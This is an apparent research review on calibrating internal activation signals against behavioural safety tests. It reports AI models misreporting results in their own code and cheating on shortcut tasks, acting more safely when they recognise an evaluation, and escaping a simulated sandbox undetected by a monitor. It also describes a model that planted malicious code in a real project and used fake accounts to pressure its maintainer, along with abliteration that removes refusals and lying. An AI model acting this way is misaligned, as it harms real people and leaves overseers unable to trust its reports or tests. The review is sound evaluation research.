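Messenger set out to detect models stripped of their safety training without testing their behaviour. The signal is the separation between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, measured on matched pairs such as a question about building a bomb at home and one about building a birdhouse. The activations are taken at the last token, from whichever layer between 40% and 80% of the model's depth separates the pairs best. Messenger then compares each model's separation with its compliance on 20 harmful requests, using behaviour only to check the signal and not to calibrate it.

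Among the 14 models, those with higher separation tended to have lower compliance. The Pearson correlation was −0.546 (p = 0.043), so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance by this measure. The Spearman rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423 (p = 0.13), and could be due to chance. Nine of the 14 models are Llama models or derivatives of them, so the 14 are not independent observations.

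Most of the relation between separation and compliance comes from five models with a separation below 1.5, which complied with 75% to 95% of the requests. Two are base models, two are fine-tuned versions of Llama from the Dolphin series, whose training data leaves out refusals, and one is Mistral's official 7B chat model. Messenger's method rightly flags the Mistral model, which a buyer might have trusted because of its label. The six other official chat models all had a separation above 4.5. Their compliance ranged from 5% to 57% and had a correlation of only 0.04 with separation. Separation can apparently identify models with very little safety training, but it could not rank the rest by compliance.

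Some modified models kept a high separation and complied with nearly everything:

| Model | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | 5% |
| The same model, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 57% |
| The same model, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to drop refusals (DarkIdol) | 5.45 | 97% |

Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove the refusal direction. In Llama, the edit lowered separation noticeably, to just under 3.5, Messenger's pass mark. In Gemma, the person who made the edit used a different method because the standard one had not worked, and compliance rose from 5% to 100% with almost no change in separation. The edited and original Gemma models had nearly identical separation across layers, and DarkIdol's separation did not drop below 4.01 at any layer.

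Separation may measure only whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as a harmfulness probe does, which would explain the failures. Messenger's second check compares the direction between the clusters with the same direction in a trusted original model and requires a cosine of at least 0.8. On the edited Gemma, the cosine averaged 0.84 but fell to 0.70 at some layers. DarkIdol passed this check as well. The check can be used only when a trusted original exists.

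Anchoring the signal to the edited Gemma's own behaviour would not make it informative. The model complied with all 20 requests, so its calibration map would give 100% compliance at every signal value.

Twenty requests also leave a lot of uncertainty about compliance itself. If a model complies with 10 of 20, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 30% to 70%. For Gemma, which complied with 1 of 20, it runs from about 1% to 24%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side of 50% would take nearly 400 requests. Most of the differences among the ordinary chat models could therefore be due to chance.

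The labels also have problems. Messenger sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers by searching for refusal phrases, and the published rates are consistent with counting a partial answer as half a refusal. A base model that continues a harmful request with unrelated text doesn't produce a refusal phrase, so this method may count the response as compliant.

The separation scores are noisy too. The method picks the best direction and layer for a small set of prompts, which pushes the scores up. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, outside its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger measured separation for three safety concepts in each model, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass mark. The true relation may be stronger than −0.546, but noise can't explain the two clearest counterexamples, whose compliance is close to 100%.

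### Words the model is ready to use

Prosvirnin and colleagues also built their signal without behavioural data and then compared it with harmful responses. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer affects those at the last layer, averaged over 100 calibration texts. They applied it to the activations at the last prompt token to rank the words that the model could bring into its answer. They then counted how many of the top 100 tokens at each layer were on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", and added up the counts over all layers.

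SafetyAUC is the AUROC of this total for separating dangerous prompts from harmless ones. The dangerous prompts were 313 from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and the harmless controls were 320 prompts with alarming wording. StrongREJECT's grader, a small fine-tuned language model, scored each response to the dangerous prompts from 0 to 1, and the behavioural measure is the share of these responses that scored above 0.5.

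They tested six models with weights stored at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory but introduces small errors throughout the model. The results at 16 and 4 bits were:

| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit | SafetyAUC, 4-bit | Harmful responses, 16-bit | Harmful responses, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
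| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training (SafeRL) | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

At 16 bits, the abliterated model has by far the lowest SafetyAUC and the most harmful responses, and the small Qwen model is worse than the ordinary 4B and 8B models on both measures. The correlation between SafetyAUC and the rate of harmful responses is −0.93 over all six models, but it weakens to −0.27 without the abliterated model. Four of the other five models have almost the same SafetyAUC but very different rates of harmful responses, though grading error may inflate the SafeRL model's rate.

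Abliteration lowered SafetyAUC sharply in Qwen but barely changed Messenger's separation in Gemma. This could be because the models and editing recipes differ, or because the word list includes terms typical of refusals, such as "cannot" and "apologize". SafetyAUC probably measures a mixture of recognising danger and preparing to refuse, and abliteration targets the preparation to refuse.

A similar list of words that suggest willingness to help, such as "sure" and "step", gave a misleading comparison between models. Gemma refused 95.8% of dangerous requests and Qwen3-8B refused 75.4%, yet the list made Gemma look more willing to help with them. A random dangerous prompt scored higher on the list than a random harmless one 66% of the time in Gemma and 24% of the time in Qwen. Prosvirnin and colleagues think this is because Gemma's polite refusals and offers of other help use the same vocabulary.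 They advise against comparing this measure across model families.

Changing a model's precision tests whether a change in the signal predicts a change in behaviour within that model. At 8 bits SafetyAUC moved by at most 0.011, while the number of harmful responses fell from 7 to 1 in Gemma and rose from 108 to 117 in the SafeRL model. At 4 bits SafetyAUC dropped most clearly in the smallest Qwen model, from 0.895 to 0.854, but its harmful responses also fell, from 64 to 59. The abliterated model fits the expected pattern better, as its SafetyAUC rose and its harmful responses fell from 283 to 274. Prosvirnin and colleagues describe this as a partial return of refusal, although they counted no outright refusals from that model at either precision.

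None of the six models gave more harmful responses at 4 bits than at 16, and the grader's average score rose in only one, Qwen3-4B, by 0.01. But the researchers' combined measure, SafetyAUC minus the willingness signal, worsened by 0.044 to 0.088 in all three ordinary Qwen models. The researchers propose holding back a quantized model if either SafetyAUC or the combined measure shows a statistically significant decline. In their own data, this rule could hold back models that were no more harmful in the behavioural test than their 16-bit versions.

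They argue that the internal signal can reveal damage before harmful responses increase. That may be right, since StrongREJECT's prompts are plain requests and a weakened model might fail only under a cleverer attack. To show it, researchers would have to attack the quantized models harder and find that those with the largest internal decline fail most often.

### Versions of one model

Comparisons are easier among versions of one model, which usually share a width, a tokenizer and many of the directions in their activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) looks for directions that correspond to character traits, mainly sycophancy (insincere flattery), evil and a tendency to make up facts. A persona vector is the average activation over responses that show a trait minus the average over responses that don't. Given a description of the trait, an automated pipeline writes the prompts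 that draw out both kinds of response.

The researchers tested the vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The activation along the vector, measured before the response began, predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. Adding the vector to the activations produced the trait, which is evidence that the vector influences behaviour.

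This comes close to anchoring, because the vector and the trait scores both come from the responses of the model under study, but the researchers compared the two without fitting a calibration map. The test is also fairly easy, because a vector could do well just by reflecting that the system prompt asked for an evil assistant. A harder test would hold the system prompt fixed and use the vector to predict which of the model's responses will be evil.

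Their training experiments are more useful for judging trends. The researchers built many datasets that bring out one or more of the traits, including one of maths problems with wrong solutions, and fine-tuned the models on each. The distance a model's activations moved along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model showed. Each dataset is like a treatment in a clinical trial, so this is one of the few experiments to compare changes in a signal with changes in behaviour across many modifications of the same model.

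The vectors also predicted the effects of training in advance. The researchers measured how far the responses in a dataset lay along a vector compared with the model's own responses to the same prompts, and this difference predicted the trait after training. They also tested the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. Models fine-tuned on the samples with the largest differences showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random samples, and those fine-tuned on the samples with the smallest differences usually showed less. The method also identified some harmful samples that a language-model judge had missed. A claim about trends requires this kind of forecast, but most of the datasets were designed to cause large changes, and two successive releases from a careful developer would probably differ much less.

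The same recipe works less evenly on unrelated models. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait intractable if a model doesn't show it by default and steering barely increases it. Of 19 general personality and style traits, four were intractable in gpt-oss and none in Qwen. They could not extract a vector for evil from gpt-oss because the model refused to write the evil responses needed to compute the average.

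A vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss worked in the original model, so the direction existed there even though the recipe failed to extract it. A chart of "evil" scores across models would have a gap for gpt-oss because the model refused.

Even between versions of one model, a signal can stay the same while behaviour gets worse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines the effects of further training a chat model on harmless data, such as the Alpaca instructions. After this training, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests remained at the last token of the request. At the last token of the chat template, however, the gap along the refusal direction shrank where refusals had weakened. A developer who tracked only the first signal would see no change as the model began to answer harmful requests.

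The same experiments show that probes with an almost perfect AUROC on familiar data can do worse on data from new sources. On 202 pairs of requests with equal word counts, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.999. On requests from sources they had not seen, it was 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary questions and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless questions written to look harmful, even in the model with no further training.

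### Harmful behaviour and self-description

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad output can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. The paper compares six versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that differ only in a short final stage of training. The six training sets contained insecure code and bad advice on finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security.

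Each version answered each of 350 questions ten times, and a language model graded the answers for harm on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers also showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which it resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the badly behaved system |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, medicine, extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% |
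| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security | 97% | 0% |
| Law | 92% | 0% |

In another test, each version had to pick out its own answer from a pair. The finance version recognised 99% of its harmful answers, while the insecure-code version recognised 14% of its harmful answers and 97% of its harmless ones. The division was similar but less sharp in versions of Llama 3.1 70B. An indicator calibrated to these models' self-reports would have rated three of the six as safe.

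In a preliminary analysis of the Qwen versions, the researchers trained one probe for harmful answers and another for unfavourable self-assessments. Within each version, the harm probe's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the layer and version, and the self-assessment probe's was above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. Harm probes trained on one version and tested on another did better than chance for all 30 combinations, and the self-assessment probes transferred even better.

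The transfer suggests that the versions represent harmful answers in a similar way, as one would expect of models with a common parent. However, all the versions answered the same 350 questions, so a probe could do better than chance by recognising topics that every version tends to answer harmfully. The activations were also averaged over the finished answer, so the probe detects harm in text the model has already written, whereas an outcome probe has to predict it from the prompt.

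Within every version, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the two separately, which would explain how a model can give harmful answers while describing itself as safe. But the directions were just as close to perpendicular in the three versions whose behaviour and self-description agreed, so the angle alone doesn't explain why the two diverged in the other three. The tasks also call for very different answers, advice in one and often just a label or a number in the other, and this alone could make the directions differ. The behavioural result matters more than the angle when choosing an anchor, because self-description was the wrong label to calibrate against in half of these models, no matter how easily a probe could predict it.

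## How errors in behavioural tests enter the indicator

A model's responses in behavioural tests are a better source of labels than its self-description, but these labels can also be wrong, because a test may record something different from what the model would do outside it. An indicator calibrated against these labels reproduces their errors.

### The map learns the recorded label

For a given request, let Y be the recorded label, as before, and let T be 1 if the model would comply outside the test and 0 if it would not. An auditor wants P(T = 1 | s), the true probability of compliance at score s. But the auditor only has Y, so the calibration map estimates

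P(Y = 1 | s) = (1 − h(s)) · P(T = 1 | s) + f(s) · P(T = 0 | s),

where h(s) is the share of true failures at that score that the test records as safe, and f(s) is the share of safe cases that it records as harmful. The map is right only if both errors are zero or happen to cancel.

Suppose a model would comply with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the test records 80 of those 100 as safe. An outcome probe then trains on 80 failures labelled as safe behaviour. The map has to match the recorded rate, so its mean probability of failure is 2% instead of 10%. It also looks well calibrated on held-out requests, since their labels have the same error. More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. The 95% interval for the rate is about 1.1% to 2.9% with 1,000 requests and 1.9% to 2.1% with 100,000.

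How much the ranking worsens depends on which failures the test misses. If the test misses the same share of failures at every score, the estimated probabilities all shrink by the same factor and riskier requests still rank above safer ones. But the misses may depend on something the activations represent, such as signs that the prompt comes from a test. An outcome probe can then learn those signs and give low scores to the failures the test missed.

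A behavioural test has these errors with or without a probe. Anchoring adds a further danger, because an auditor may treat the indicator as independent evidence. The indicator will agree with the test because the auditor fitted it to the test.

### Where the labels go wrong

Judges are one source of error. In one scenario of the Fujitsu audit, they disagreed so much that the choice of judge could have changed the map. Li and colleagues removed each judge's own vote from the label when scoring that judge, but they note that several judges can still make the same error.

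Many graders give a score instead of a verdict, so the tester has to choose a cut-off above which a response counts as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues warn that results depend on this cut-off as well as on the grader. The choice of cut-off can even reverse a trend. Suppose a grader scores 1,000 responses from each of two models. The older model has 60 responses above 0.7 and 40 between 0.5 and 0.7, while the newer one has 30 and 90. From the older model to the newer, the rate of harmful responses rises from 10% to 12% with a cut-off of 0.5, but falls from 6% to 3% with a cut-off of 0.7.

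A model's account of its own work can also mislead a human reviewer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, on tasks with tempting shortcuts and skimmed the runs that the graders had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the graders seem to have bugs. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code by enough to matter.

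Some tests also count inability as safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a phone, separates unsafe actions from safe ones and from failures to do anything useful. When the researchers removed the screenshots in 200 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of useless responses rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Calculated from these averages, the unsafe share of the remaining cases barely changed, from about 20% to 18%. Across models, the ability to avoid useless responses correlated at 0.906 with general performance on phone tasks. A weak model can therefore look safer than it is, and a more capable successor can look less safe simply because it manages to act.

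The same problem arises when a test counts only successful violations. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases in one kind of scenario and succeeded in 41%. The two figures come from different versions of the test environment, so the gap only roughly measures how many attempts a count of successes would miss.

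Testing a narrow set of requests causes another error, which can differ between models. In the same experiments, Mistral 7B kept to the rules in the baseline scenarios but broke them much more often when the scenarios were ambiguous or complex. Llama 3.1 already had a raised violation rate in the baseline scenarios. A test with only baseline scenarios would therefore understate Mistral's violations more than Llama's, and adding thousands of similar scenarios would not correct this.

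Some failures are too rare to appear in most test samples. If a model fails once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of recording no failures. In the other 10% of tests, the recorded rate is at least ten times too high, so the estimate is right only on average over many tests. When a test records no failures, a step function fitted to its labels gives every request a failure probability of zero, and two models whose true rates differ tenfold can look identical.

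Existing tests already run into this limit. In one check of the Fujitsu audit, only two of 200 responses were unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. In another scenario, all the behavioural labels were the same, so AUROC was undefined. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage research and found no confirmed cases (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). That left no positive cases to calibrate an indicator on, as with misleading reports by Claude Opus 5.

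Developers may also train on the tests, either deliberately or because public benchmarks end up in the training data. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in general, but training has removed its compliance on 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 requests. The benchmark will record about 40 failures, a rate of 4%. Splitting the benchmark into calibration and held-out requests will not reveal the problem, since both parts contain the same share of familiar requests. If the training also taught the model to refuse similar new requests, part of the improvement is real, but the benchmark can't show how much.

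### How a false trend arises

An error that stays the same from model to model distorts a trend less than one that changes. In the invented examples below, a hidden failure is a failure that would occur outside the test but that the test records as safe.

| Model | True failure rate | Failures hidden under test | Anchored indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| A2 | 10% | 40% | 6% |
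| A3 | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| B1 | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| B2 | 8% | 40% | 4.8% |
| B3 | 5% | 40% | 3% |

In the A series, the indicator falls by more than three-quarters although the models are no safer. In the B series, the indicator is too low for every model, but it falls by half, as the true rate does, although the drop is 3 percentage points instead of 5. Someone defending anchoring can therefore rely on the relative trend even though the levels are wrong, provided the hidden share stays the same. Calibration checks can't distinguish the two series, because all six maps could fit their recorded labels perfectly.

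If the test makes no errors in the other direction, a model with true rate t and hidden share h has a recorded rate r = t(1 − h). For two successive models,

r₂ / r₁ = (t₂ / t₁) × (1 − h₂) / (1 − h₁).

The more failures a test already misses, the less its miss rate has to rise to create a false trend. A miss rate of 10% would have to rise to 55% to halve the recorded failure rate with no change in safety, but a miss rate of 80% would only have to rise to 90%.

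An auditor who can put limits on the hidden share can still draw some conclusions. If that share is between 10% and 40% for both models, a fall in the recorded rate from 9% to 3% means the true rate has at least halved. If it could be anywhere between 10% and 80%, a fall from 9% to 2% is compatible with no improvement.

A constant false-positive rate does distort the relative trend. If the test recorded every failure in the B series but also counted 3% of safe cases as harmful, the recorded failure rate would fall from 12.7% to 7.9%, a drop of 38% instead of the true 50%.

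### Does the hidden share change with capability?

UK AISI, which tests frontier models before release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

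One of AISI's experiments measured how often models avoid detection. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what they can access) while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A tester who relied on the monitor would have recorded those escapes as safe. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so the figure does not rise with every release. The experiment measured what models can do when asked to escape, and they may not try to escape in ordinary use.

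Test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under evaluation, is also becoming more common. In 96% of runs in another pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic measures a narrower form of awareness. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine what the model represents internally during an audit, and a judge decides whether recognising a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such an effect in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Test awareness has also risen in Chinese models, which went from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to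 detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, the lab behind that finding, named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that can recognise a test.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) shows how awareness complicates a trend. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The exercise ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

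Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises to test whether other models would do the same (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
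| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the large drop after Mythos 5 to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to raise the possibility of an alignment test in their reasoning. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the drop.

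The OpenAI figures have other problems. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so its 0% may partly reflect inability. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes its target is fake may attack more readily than it would in real use, so Astra's 32% could be too high. An indicator calibrated against these results would therefore have errors that differ between models and may be in opposite directions.

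### Stated awareness and actual behaviour

A model that mentions a possible test has not necessarily changed its behaviour. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of the cases where it would otherwise fail, and behaves safely in a share c of those because of it. Test awareness then hides a × c of the failures, which is about 5% if a is 96% and c is 5%, but 34% if a is 43% and c is 80%. Given AISI's 96%, a could be high, but that figure covers all runs, not just those where the model would otherwise fail, and shows only that the model considered the possibility of a test. It can't be used to estimate c. cheema makes the same complaint about Anthropic's published figures, which contain little on how far awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

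A model's statements about its situation can also be a poor guide to its actions. Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as simulated, so it might have attacked only because it believed they weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulator, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

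The edits changed the model's answers about the target without changing its behaviour. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. A safety test of direct questions would have recorded many of these cases as safe.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it the test's objective had a large effect, and correct and wrong objectives moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was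 largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective themselves. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its results more than whether it recognises that it is being tested.

The most direct evidence that the effect changes between versions comes from peralice, who added one sentence to the start of a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The sentence told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

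| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 7% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 79% |

Cheating fell by 40% from one version to the next without peralice's sentence and by 87% with it. If an auditor had tested both models with the sentence and fitted a calibration map to each, the indicator would have made the improvement look more than twice as large as it did without the sentence. Peralice's result may still be compatible with OpenAI's finding that simply announcing an evaluation changes little, because the sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures. Peralice's result comes from one obviously artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

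Counting only stated awareness also misses cases. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test during the exercises, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Written reasoning may also become less informative. The AISI report found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over very long texts. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A newer model that mentions tests less often may therefore be no less aware of them.

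The B series depends on the hidden share staying constant from model to model. Nobody has measured how it changes over a long series of models, but the assumption looks doubtful for recent releases. Monitors miss more of some models' actions than of others', awareness is rising, and in the one direct comparison the effect of awareness on behaviour differed greatly between neighbouring versions. Until developers measure that effect for each model, a fall in an anchored indicator is weak evidence that a new model is safer.

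### When the signal and the label disagree

Anchoring treats the recorded label as correct, so when a high score is followed by a response recorded as safe, fitting the map counts this against the signal whatever the cause. The signal is sometimes wrong, but the judge may also have missed the harm, the model may have been unable to carry out the request, or it may have behaved safely only because it recognised a test.

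Suppose an internal signal gives 200 requests a high score, and the behavioural test records 20 harmful responses and 180 safe ones. If 60 of those 180 are harmful responses that the test missed, the true rate of harm is 40%, but the calibration map gives 10%. Before calibration, an analyst who saw 180 safe results despite high scores might have investigated some of them and found the missed failures. After calibration, those results no longer stand out, because nine in ten requests with a 10% probability of harm are expected to end safely.

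Retraining the probe on the recorded labels also teaches it to give the 60 hidden failures low scores. If a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, activations that represent this recognition will predict safe labels. The probe may then use test awareness as evidence of safety. Its AUROC and calibration on the test will improve, but it will be less useful for finding failures outside the test.

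Disagreements can also reveal a fragile defence, which Prosvirnin and colleagues hope to detect with their internal signal. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes models that do as well on every static safety audit as the safety-trained model they come from, yet behave harmfully after one small intervention. If an internal signal showed this weakness, anchoring it to those audits would lower the warning to match the model's good results.

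Trusting the signal whenever it disagrees with the test would be no better than always trusting the test, because some apparent detections are only mislabelled refusals, as in the study by Mishra and colleagues. Telling a false alarm from a hidden failure requires evidence from outside the original test. This is harder for deception, because even a full record of what a model did may not show what it believed.

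## When the concern is what the model believes or intends

A judge can usually tell from a request and a response whether a model has complied. Lying is harder to label because most researchers in this area define it as stating something the model believes to be false. For example, two models might both tell a user that they have no information about the user's gender. If a developer has trained one of them to assume that every user is a woman and to conceal this, its answer is a lie, even though the same answer from the other model is true.

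*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) distinguishes contextual falsehoods from introspective ones. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, as when an agent reports that a test passed after its own tool showed a failure. A judge can label it by reading the transcript. To label an introspective falsehood, such as a denial of a hidden goal, the judge needs information about the model that isn't in the transcript. An auditor who wants to calibrate an indicator of lying therefore needs labels for what the model believed, which a behavioural test doesn't record.

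### Why clear examples of deception are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and so can't find out whether a detector works. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example as strategic deception requires a claim about the model's goals as well as its beliefs.

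Under one practical notion of belief, a model believes something to the extent that assuming so helps us predict its behaviour. This works fairly well for animals because we know roughly what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a cupboard, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and in an ordinary conversation the only actions we can observe are more statements.

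One obstacle is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any plan, whereas a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have learned a habit of wording, and the summaries would look the same either way.

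Role-play is another obstacle. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing a story. MASK would label the response dishonest, although a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When asked who had probably written prompts like these, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

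A prompt can also change what a model believes. In one case study, Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly after a MASK scenario, and this also worked when the system prompt told it to pretend to be Qwen. But when the prompt said that it was Qwen, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen unless the researchers gave it strong contrary evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. They think this prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, the claim was honest, and it would be wrong to label it a lie because Gemini gives its real name in other contexts.

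They considered five workarounds and found none sufficient:

- Labelling known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent removes the question of motive, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes.
- Written reasoning that states an intention to deceive gives a clear label. But deception that the model never writes down then counts as honesty, and a detector could succeed just by recognising written admissions.
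- Researchers can train a chosen belief into a model, but they have to check that it took hold. If they also train the model to hide the belief, asking about it no longer works as a check.
- Agents in realistic tasks take actions that can contradict their words, but their behaviour has more possible explanations.
- Detectors trained on simple lies may generalise to strategic deception. Nobody can confirm this without the missing examples.

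The Claude Mythos 5 incident shows the problem with realistic tasks. The fake accounts look like clear deception, but the model had described the people involved as simulated.

### Lie detection across 31 models

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about beliefs, for example that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. A calibration map for lying would produce numbers of this kind, so anchoring a lying indicator means relying on the strong hope.

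They tested four detectors. The first was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation and the model's written reasoning and graded its confidence that the model had lied. The second was the Apollo probe, whose published detection rate they had corrected, and which read activations across the response. For the third, their own Did-You-Lie probe, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read the activations at the "yes" or "no". For the fourth, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classified the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

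In the first set of tests, models answered trivia questions under system prompts that either told them to be honest or gave them an instruction or a motive to lie. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Rank correlations between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

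Individual models departed a good deal from the trend. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 on Qwen3.5-27B but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, which ranked highest on the capability index. On Gemma 4 31B, it scored 0.68, while the Apollo probe scored 0.95. Some labels may also be wrong because a model given a role may adopt the false belief, so Cooney and colleagues use this test mainly to compare detectors. On their own, these results would still suggest that lies become easier to detect as models improve.

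### Thirteen models trained to lie

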